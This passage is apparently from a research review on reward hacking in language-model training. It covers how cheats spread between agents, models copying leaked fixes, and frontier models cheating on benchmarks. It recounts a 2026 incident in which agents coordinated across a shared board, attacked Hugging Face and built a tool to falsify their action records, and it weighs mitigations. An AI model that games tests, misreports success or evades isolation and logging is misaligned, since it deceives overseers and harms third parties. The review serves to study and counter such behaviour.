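A small share of cheats grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. R works like the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people each infected person infects.

Suppose each agent sees five solutions and has a 10 per cent chance of copying a cheat when it sees one, so kθ₁ is 0.5. On easy problems, where 80 per cent of attempts pass honestly, R is 0.625, and a 1 per cent share of cheats falls to about 0.6 per cent with the next agent and 0.4 per cent with the one after. On hard problems, where 25 per cent pass honestly, R is 2, and the share rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent and then 4 per cent. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but the share grows on hard problems because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats.

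The discovery cost F doesn't appear in R, so a high F means agents rarely discover the exploit but doesn't affect how far it spreads afterwards. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly separates discovery from spread, comparing the origin of an unsafe strategy to a mutation and its adoption by other agents to contagion.

Hu and colleagues estimated R from separate experiments and compared it with what happened in the chains. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was 3.4 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the cheat came with comments that justified it, and below 1 when it didn't. The chains grew as such comments became common. R was below 1 and cheating declined for the same model on the full set of problems and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets.

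The researchers also tested the role of honest solutions by replacing a fraction π of the candidate solutions in each round with correct ones. They estimated that cheating would stop growing when π reached about 0.53. Cheating grew with no replacements, persisted at π = 0.36, and declined at 0.53 and 0.69. In the example with R = 2, replacing one in every five candidates with a correct solution would bring R down to 1.

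Checking solutions before agents share them has a similar effect. If a verifier accepts a fraction a_H of cheats and a_N of honest solutions that pass, R is multiplied by a_H/a_N. With R = 2, a verifier that accepts 90 per cent of honest solutions stops the growth if it accepts fewer than 45 per cent of cheats. In a separate test, verifiers blocked most cheats but also rejected some real solutions. Most verifiers let more cheats through when they could see that the weak tests had passed.

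The theorem applies only when cheats are rare. If cheats already make up a large share of the shared solutions, that share can keep growing even when R is below 1, because an agent that sees four cheats may be much more likely to copy one than an agent that sees a single cheat. Chance can also end the chain when R is above 1. In the hard-problem example, where R is 2, an agent that makes 100 attempts when 1 per cent of the shared solutions are cheats has about a 60 per cent chance of producing no cheats.

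### The discovery cost that nobody measured

None of these experiments started with an exploit that took long to find. o4-mini cheated without encouragement, but in the arithmetic task it was given the test file and asked to return an edited copy, so it hardly had to search. In the Anthropic study and in the work on source agents, the researchers wrote the exploits down. These experiments are good evidence that a model can use an exploit it didn't discover, but they don't show how much effort that saves when exploits are hard to find. To measure this, researchers could count the steps a model needs to reach its first exploit with and without another model's record.

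The researchers also did not fix the loopholes. Each student or target faced the same kind of weak test as the model it learned from, so an inherited exploit kept working and the reuse count (N) had no limit. If a developer repaired the tests before training the next model, the student would inherit an exploit that no longer earned reward. The results on HumanEval suggest that the student might still inherit some tendency to cheat in other ways.

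The experiments have also tested the two main routes only separately. The arithmetic experiment covers one teacher and one generation of students. The targets in the chains copied exploits from text in their context, and their weights never changed, so they would lose access to the exploit once the shared code was gone. But their cheats passed the weak tests, so a filter like the one applied to o4-mini's solutions would keep those cheats as training examples for a later model.

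## Reports from production training, benchmarks and deployed agents

Models also reuse exploits in situations that no researcher set up. The best-documented case is a coding environment that accidentally contains the answer to its task. If the files of the postage task still included a later version of the program with the right price, a model could copy the correction instead of working it out. Looking for a finished version would also work in any other environment with the same kind of leftover, whatever the bug.

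### How one flaw reaches thousands of tasks

Many coding tasks start from an old version of a project. Gui explains that restoring the old version doesn't delete later ones, which can contain the answer and stay in storage until someone removes them. The answer can also remain in a built copy (a ready-to-run version of the program) or in a second copy of the project elsewhere on the machine.

Developers automate this work, so a missing cleanup step can leave the same kind of leftover in every task a pipeline produces. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a pipeline that made about 800,000 tasks by planting bugs in existing projects. If even 1 per cent of those tasks shared a flaw, an exploit would work on 8,000 of them, far more than the 12 uses the postage exploit needs to break even.

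Large training runs also give a model many chances to find such a flaw. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes updates that each used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts per task, or about 25,000 attempts. If an exploit worked in every environment and one attempt in 100,000 found it by chance, it would turn up about once every four updates.

Later models may encounter the same flaw because the Qwen team stores environments for reuse and Xiaomi has published some of its own for other developers to train on.

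*One to More, More to One* (2026) separates copying a fix from interfering with tests, because copied code may work well. It makes this distinction after an audit of pilot runs in which agents recovered official fixes from leftover history and public websites. A customer who complained about postage would be happy with a copied fix. But the developer wanted to train a model that can repair programs, and the next customer's bug won't come with a stored fix.

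### Copied answers during training

*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports how common copying became in one early training run. The team, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, trained models with 27 billion parameters on several kinds of task at once. In CodeWorld, one of the collections of environments, the model has to add a feature to a program from a written description. In the early run, 12.33 per cent of all CodeWorld attempts took the answer from code left in the environment, as did 42.84 per cent of the attempts that earned a reward.

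Dividing each group's share of rewarded attempts by its share of all attempts gives about 3.5 (42.84/12.33) for attempts that copied and about 0.65 (57.16/87.67) for the rest. An attempt that copied was therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. The comparison is rough, since the leftovers may have been in tasks that were easier or harder than average.

The same figures imply that even if every copied answer earned a reward, only about 19 per cent of honest attempts can have earned one, so each reward for honest work took at least five attempts on average. In the team's screening of the CodeWorld tasks, a different model failed all eight tries on about 83 per cent of them.

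The team also found models copying on two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. In one SWE-bench task, the model took the fix from the project's history. In a FeatureBench task, it recovered the code from a neighbouring folder and then had to do a small amount of work to fix errors in how the pieces fitted together. The same strategy of looking for a finished version worked in both benchmarks and in training.

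Zhang and colleagues don't report how many attempts came before the first copied answer, so we don't know how much training it took to discover copying. The starting model may even have learned to copy in its earlier training. They also don't compare the number of steps in copied and honest successes. The percentages come from a run with a problem serious enough to investigate, and a team that looks for copying and finds none has less reason to publish a figure. After the investigation, the team removed the leaks it had found.

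### Searching for answers that are not there

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui tested whether models still look for a stored answer when there isn't one. The tasks were 20 changes to three large public projects: Linux, the video software FFmpeg, and LLVM, a set of tools for building programs. Gui removed all later versions, blocked the internet and let the models read files but not change them. The environment contained no fixes to recover, so the results count attempts to find one.

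Gui ran eight models three times on each task, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. At least one of the eight made an attempt in 18 of the 20 tasks. The other two tasks were to correct an email address in a copyright notice and to add a missing file-type label. The table covers nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. It omits a repair to FFmpeg's build system, where inspecting the installed software is a normal part of the work.

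| Model | Tasks with at least one attempt to find the answer, out of nine |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |

Gui doesn't present the results as a ranking, and three runs per task are too few to support one. Some of the counted behaviour, such as listing the contents of system folders, could be innocent.

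The models usually started with honest work and began searching when it stalled. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that people often build benchmarks by restoring an old version of a project, so the fix might still be in the files. It searched more and more widely, found nothing, and went back to planning its own fix. It was reusing knowledge of how developers make such environments, which applies to many tasks.

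A habit like this can save effort even if it usually fails. Let ℓ be the share of environments that contain the answer. A model that always looks first pays e for the search and still has to do the honest work in the remaining environments, so its average cost is e + (1 − ℓ)h. Looking first is cheaper than going straight to honest work when

ℓ > e/h.

In the postage example, where the search takes 3 steps and honest work takes 30, searching first saves steps on average if more than one environment in ten contains the answer. A wider search of 15 steps would save steps only if more than half contained it. The threshold matters less for a model that searches only after honest work has stalled, because by then it is unlikely to earn the reward any other way.

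Gui concludes that the models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked their answers. This is plausible, since copying earned rewards in the Maco-RL run. But Gui tested finished models without access to their training. The models could also have picked up the habit from published accounts of leaky benchmarks, from another model's worked solutions, or from programmers, who often check whether somebody has already fixed a bug. Training two copies of one model on the same tasks, one on leaky versions and one on clean versions, would help separate these explanations.

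The study lacks two figures needed for a cost estimate, the number of training attempts before discovery and the cost of an honest success. It also has no running cost for a successful copy, because no copy succeeded. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating and left out the GPT and Qwen models for technical reasons, so the rates don't describe ordinary coding work.

### Copying when the answer is available

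Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Jain's team at the coding tool Cursor. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at the SWE-bench Pro benchmark by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. According to the auditor, 63 per cent of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. The fix came from the public web in 57 per cent of all attempts and from stored history in 9 per cent.

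The team then removed the history and restricted internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. If 63 per cent of its successes were copies, the model had solved about 55 per cent of the tasks by copying, yet it lost only 14 percentage points when copying became difficult. It could apparently have solved about three quarters of the copied tasks honestly. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why it copied on those tasks, although retrieving a fix may still have taken less work than deriving one.

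Claude Opus 4.8 made no such attempts in Gui's study, apart from ordinary inspection in the build-system task. The two settings differed in several ways. Jain's agents had internet access and worked on a public benchmark, and Jain found that copying increased when the instructions told a model to keep working without stopping. A low rate in one environment is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in another. For example, the older Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point when Cursor closed the leaks, but Rogero reports that METR saw it try to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of a different set of coding tasks.

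Jain's figures come close to showing that e was below h, because the model copied on many tasks it could have done honestly. But they don't include the steps or money spent on either method. They also come from Cursor, which sells coding tools and prefers its own benchmark, although it published a larger drop, of 20.7 points, for its own model.

### Frontier models since 2025

Models have also cheated on tests without using leaked answers. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 0.7 per cent of its attempts at HCAST, a large collection of mostly software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually cheated in every attempt at one of them. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier, though the tasks may also have been harder.

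METR had already found that o3, in a task based on programming contests, often wrongly assumed that the solutions were stored nearby and wrote code to read them. OpenAI reported in the same year that a model in one of its training runs had found exploits that worked across its coding environments. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, from the same period, argued that models could learn to cheat on the training tasks that were flawed and then cheat on new tasks.

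METR's numbers don't show how much effort it took to discover the exploits, because METR saw only the finished model and not its attempts during training. METR also didn't compare the effort of cheating with the effort of succeeding honestly. To find cases of cheating, it inspected unusually high scores on RE-Bench and used another model to flag suspicious attempts on HCAST. When METR compared the two methods on one set of attempts, each missed cases that the other found, so the true rate was probably higher. The examples it chose to publish may be unusually clear.

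More recent models have cheated in more elaborate ways. Rogero describes METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up, and METR no longer considered the scores a robust measure of the model's ability. It is unsettled whether stronger models cheat more in general. Rogero cites two studies in which stronger models mostly cheated more, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite.

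The research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. According to Rogero, nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained a severe case. No reward was at stake in those sessions, so the behaviour may be a habit from training, but the records don't show where it came from or whether it saved the agents any effort.

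### The July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of a search for a cheat that many agents could use. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, read the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices and described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* what the agents shared.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 later joined the attack.

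Many of these agents had tasks with no honest solution because the specified flaw couldn't be used to break in. Within hours, the agents had shared a general way to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account with the same title, puts the time at four hours. Just over 50 agents joined the board in its first few hours. If 50 agents had spent four hours each on the method, the search would have taken 200 agent-hours, or ten minutes for each of the 1,200 agents that eventually used the board. This is only an illustration, since it leaves out whatever the agents had learned beforehand.

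A published description of ExploitGym led the agents to expect the grader to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so their shared method would have worked. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to make their success look legitimate, and by July 13 they hadn't found a general way to do it. In terms of the cost formula, they kept spending effort on discovery after they already had a working exploit.

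The agents attacked Hugging Face as part of this search. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, and that stealing answers mattered less. Information about the grader would have helped every agent, whatever its task, while a stolen answer would have helped with only one task.

The agents also divided up the work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Agents published tools as well as advice, including a tool that could falsify the record of an agent's own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained successful uses of this tool, all apparently small tests.

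Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chances. Wijk and colleagues attribute this cooperation partly to a general inclination to help other agents. A group can therefore make discoveries through experiments that an agent concerned only with its own episode would have no reason to try.

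Several gaps limit the investigation's use for estimating costs. Its data cover only agents that used the message board, so they can't be compared with the many thousands that didn't. OpenAI withheld some figures. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read transcripts that were too long for people, and they say these agents were often unreliable. Many participants also had broken tasks, so the cost of honest success is undefined for them.

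The incident became public because it damaged another company, and less noticeable sharing might never have been reported. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had exploited one of its internal systems for more than two months, first to pass messages and later with administrator access, before a crash in early July revealed it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued training, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate through the same system. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate the earlier activity, so the agents may have done some of the work of learning to cooperate in May and June, before the first message the researchers examined.

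## Experiments that shorten an exploit's useful life

An exploit that takes a long search to find is worthwhile only if the model reuses it, so developers can remove the advantage by ending the reuse early. In the cost formula, patches and altered tests lower the reuse count (N), penalties add a recurring cost, and making tasks solvable lowers the cost of honest work (h). Developers can also delete the part of a model that learned the exploit, or reward a model for reporting a flaw instead of using it.

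### Tests that change

Developers patch some exploits before training starts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection graded each solution in a separate environment so that a model's changes to its own workspace couldn't affect the grader. The company also removed leftover project history that can contain the answer.

Patches like these require developers to know about the flaw. Without that knowledge, they can still defeat a whole family of exploits by altering the tests, as sticky actions did with memorized joystick moves in Atari games. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model is given descriptions of trains and their cars, told which trains go east, and asked for a rule such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A model can cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name, and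 a simple checker accepts the list because it labels every train correctly. The altered test renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other attributes, so a real rule still works but a list of the old names matches nothing.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 updates each, one rewarded by the simple test and the other by the altered test. The maximum reward was 10. For the copy trained on the simple test, scores on the two tests rose together until about update 250 and then separated. By the end, that copy scored about 3.5 points higher on the simple test than on the altered one. For the copy trained on the altered test, the gap stayed near zero.

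Each list fits only one puzzle, but the strategy of writing lists works on every puzzle and takes little effort. Renaming removes the reward from the first use onward, without making honest work harder.

Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano got 368 lists past the simple checker, and GPT-4o got none. The researchers attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning never used the trick, while a version trained for longer used it 13 times.

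An altered test catches only exploits that depend on what was altered. A model could describe each eastbound train by the colours and lengths of its cars, without finding the general rule, and that description would still work after the renaming. Variation alone may not be enough, since it was the weakest of Thaman's four protections.

### Penalties, screening and inoculation

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) follows up experiments that the same researchers published in December 2025. In those experiments, they trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with one flaw, which let a solution replace the function meant to test it. Passing the tests earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5.

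Nobody told the model about the flaw. Before training, it replaced the function, or tried to, in 0.09 per cent of attempts, or about once every four updates of 256 attempts each. Without a safeguard, every run learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 updates. After 200 updates, the models cheated on 79 per cent of test attempts. In another 14 per cent, they solved the problem but replaced the function anyway. The test problems used various names for the function, so randomizing the name would not have stopped this exploit.

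The researchers compared three safeguards, with three runs for each version:

- **Penalties** took 3 points from any attempt that a detector flagged as cheating.
- **Screening** left flagged attempts out of the update.
- **Inoculation prompting**, which Khalifa and colleagues also tried, encouraged the exploit only during training.

With a perfect detector, penalties reduced cheating to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9 per cent. Both led to better programming than training on the same problems without the flaw. Screening was slightly less effective because the detector didn't flag attempts that solved the problem and also replaced the function. Those attempts kept earning rewards, so replacing the function became more common.

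Imperfect detectors gave less consistent results. Across all detectors, cheating rose above 20 per cent in four screening runs but only one penalty run. However, penalties for false alarms discourage good code, so at the same detector accuracy, models trained with penalties scored about 2.3 percentage points lower on programming than those trained with screening. A language model used as the detector was right only about half the time during training. Penalties based on its judgments still kept cheating low, but the model being trained learned noticeably less programming.

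The one penalty run that failed had a detector with 90 per cent accuracy. A cheating attempt earned 3.5 points if it escaped and 0.5 if it didn't, so its average reward was

0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8.

An honest attempt that failed the tests earned only 0.5, so cheating still earned more on average on problems the model couldn't solve. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1, but each false alarm would also have subtracted more points.

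Whether the penalty is strong enough also depends on the model's skill. If the detector wrongly flags a tenth of honest attempts, and the model solves a share s of the problems, an honest attempt earns 0.2 + 3s on average, which exceeds 0.8 once the model solves more than a fifth of them. The same penalty can therefore be too weak early in training and become strong enough as the model improves.

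Inoculation prompting gave only partial protection. In some runs the model ended up cheating little, and in others it learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that protected best, which described the flaw to the model, also reduced programming performance the most.

Most runs in the whole comparison ended either with almost no cheating or with cheating in 40 to 60 per cent of attempts, so an average over three runs depends heavily on luck. In the follow-up, Wong and colleagues used ten runs per setting, trained for twice as long and used more general detectors. In most runs with a simple penalty, the model still learned to cheat. The researchers concluded that no method fully stopped cheating without some loss of performance.

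### Solvable tasks

The follow-up also tested the effect of making honest work easier. Wong and colleagues built three training sets of the same size, on which the untrained model solved 20, 38 and 49 per cent of the problems. Without any safeguard, all ten runs on the hardest set learned to cheat, compared with six of ten on the easiest, where cheating also began about 70 updates later. Doubling the length of the runs on the easiest set changed little, so the easier problems apparently did more than postpone the exploit. The difference between ten and six runs could partly be chance, but the delay was statistically significant.

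This need not conflict with SimHack, where starting with easy problems made cheating start earlier. SimHack's training still ended with the hard problems, whereas Wong and colleagues replaced some of theirs.

In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by contrast, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Like Khursheed and colleagues' test problems, these programming tasks have tests that contradict the instructions. The cost formula can explain the result. An impossible task has no honest solution, so the difficulty of the original task affects only the cost of cheating. In a large project, for example, a model may have to understand a lot of code before it can cheat successfully. Making a task simpler therefore discourages cheating only if the task remains solvable.

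When every attempt at a task failed during Beam's training, Reflection had other models investigate whether the task was really difficult or its instructions, environment or grader were at fault.

### Deleting the part of the model that cheats

Another approach lets the model learn an exploit and removes it afterwards. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, added two sets of new neurons to an existing model, one to keep and one to delete. When a detector flags an attempt as cheating, the update changes only the neurons marked for deletion. Other attempts update both sets. Flagged attempts keep their reward, so training does not discourage them. The model also trains in a separate environment without the flaw, using only the neurons that will remain.

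Ward and colleagues tested this on the arithmetic puzzles from Khalifa and colleagues' work, using an eight-billion-parameter model. Their detector recognized only one of three exploits. The model used that exploit in up to 38 per cent of attempts before deletion and hardly cheated afterwards. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles after deletion than it had before training. When the researchers let every attempt update both sets and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time, so the routing itself made a difference.

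The two exploits that the detector missed never spread. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model that already earns the reward through one exploit gains little from another. The mass attackers in the Symantec records seemed to behave similarly.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on worked programming examples, half of which were cheats. They labelled only a fifth of the cheats. After they deleted the removable neurons, the model did not cheat on any of 99 new tasks, even when a prompt told it to. A model trained on perfectly filtered examples cheated on about 30 per cent of the tasks under the same prompt. Each method was run only once, and the differences were unclear without the prompt.

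Gradient routing removes the exploit before release, but it doesn't lower N during training, when the model can use the exploit freely. The exploit could still reach a later model if developers saved attempts from before the removal as worked examples.

The method can also fail if the model cheats in every attempt, because it then never practises honest work, and useful skills may end up in the neurons that developers delete. Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties were known to work badly, and their reinforcement learning experiments used simple detectors and single-response tasks.

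*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a way to limit what a model learns without having to detect exploits. During training, the method penalizes changes in the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the prompt, but leaves its answers free to change. Cheating stayed below 3 per cent on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100 per cent.

### Rewarding a model for reporting a flaw

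On a broken task, a model can earn the reward only by cheating. Giving it credit for accurately reporting the flaw provides an alternative, and developers can then fix the flaw so that the exploit no longer works.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested a reporting tool on eight finished models. All nine programming problems had faulty graders, such as ones that rejected some valid solutions. Each condition had 360 episodes.

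| Condition | Episodes with cheating |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and the rate of correct solutions did not fall. The models raised concerns about the faults in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44 per cent of all episodes, but mentioned them in their submitted answers in only 12 per cent. The tool's instructions told models that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so some of the drop in cheating may come from that advice.

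Gomez gave the models no reward for reporting. Under one proposal for training, a model whose report was accepted would receive 110 per cent of the reward for passing the task. The model would have to explain and demonstrate the flaw, several judge models would check the report, and a person would confirm it. OpenAI has also proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

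The bonus makes a report worth more than one use of the exploit, and that comparison is the one that matters when training reinforces each episode separately. An agent that cared about later episodes might still not report the exploit, because the report earns 1.1 once while the exploit could earn 1 many times. The bonus also depends on reliable judges. If a rejected report earned nothing, reporting would beat a dependable exploit only if the judges accepted more than 91 per cent of true reports.

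The obvious objection is that models would learn to report every difficult task as broken. The usual reply is that a flaw is easier to verify than to find. For example, a judge can check whether a file is missing. The proposal also includes sound tasks to catch false reports, and a model whose report is rejected must retry the task without the option to report it. Nobody has tested this scheme yet, and rewarding models for finding flaws could make them better at finding them.

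Gomez's results don't settle the objection. Of 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault, but the models had the reporting tool only on faulty problems, so the experiment couldn't measure how often they would report problems that had no fault. Gomez also cites work in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors.

Millidge proposes a "right of appeal" that uses scoring to deal with false reports. An agent could suspend a task and argue that the task is impossible or the grader is wrong. It would attach checkable evidence and state a probability, r, that the appeal will succeed. A judge that takes little compute would decide the easy cases and pass the others to more careful judges, with a person at the top. If the appeal succeeded because the task was impossible, the episode would start again.

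The agent would lose (r − o)² points, where o is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probabilities are. If the true chance of success is t, the expected loss is

t(1 − r)² + (1 − t)r² = (r − t)² + t(1 − t),

which is smallest when r = t. An agent whose appeal has a 20 per cent chance loses 0.16 points on average if it says so, and 0.80 if it claims to be certain.

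The rule discourages exaggeration more than it discourages appeals. An agent that files a hopeless appeal and gives it a 1 per cent chance loses almost nothing, although judges could leave such appeals until last. An agent loses 0.25 on average for a serious appeal with an even chance, so it might learn to avoid uncertain cases. To counter this, Millidge proposes making the agent estimate its chances at random moments and penalizing it if it gives a high probability but hasn't appealed. Developers would also include tasks they know to be impossible and penalize an agent that doesn't appeal against them. Millidge calls these mechanisms speculative and reports no experiments on them.

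### Finding another exploit after a patch

A patch stops a model from reusing one exploit, but the model keeps any skill or readiness to cheat that it gained while using it. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment with faulty judges, each time the researchers blocked one exploit, the model took up another. Similarly, in Ward and colleagues' comparison runs, a penalty eliminated the exploit that the detector recognized, but the model then used a second exploit in about 26 per cent of attempts. The starting model already used this second exploit 1.6 per cent of the time, so finding it took little or no new search.

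EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a more direct test of exploits that a model hasn't practised. The researchers fine-tuned models on some of 26 types of exploit and tested them on the rest. The GPT-OSS models cheated more on the unpractised types, but the Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to cheat.

In the longest test of repeated patching, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five simulated rule systems, and the model was still finding new loopholes at the end. Many of the later strategies kept the old mechanism and changed only enough to satisfy the wording of the patch. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but barely reduced the number of known loopholes the model eventually found.

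They also tested whether the skill carries over to other rule systems. After training only on rules based on real regulations, the best version of the model found at least two thirds of the planted loopholes in each of two sets of invented systems. An untrained model given the same number of attempts found 44 and 61 per cent. The researchers picked the best version after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in favour of training, but the gap is still some evidence that practice lowers the discovery cost (F) in unfamiliar systems.

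Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* report describes an agent used in production to search the company's training environments for exploits. The agent found many that the developers had not seen in training and that their existing cleanup had missed. The developers kept patching the environments and rerunning the agent until it found no more. This tests how well the patches hold against that agent, but a later model may search better.

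These studies show models finding or adopting further exploits, but none compares the effort of searching before and after a patch. Researchers could patch an exploit halfway through training and count the attempts until the model finds the next one. They could then compare that count with the count for a second copy of the model, trained for the same time without any exploit. In the earlier example with h = 10 and e = 1, if finding each new exploit takes F = 1,000, cheating takes less total effort than honest work only when each exploit lasts more than 111 uses. If practice reduced F to 200, 23 uses would be enough.
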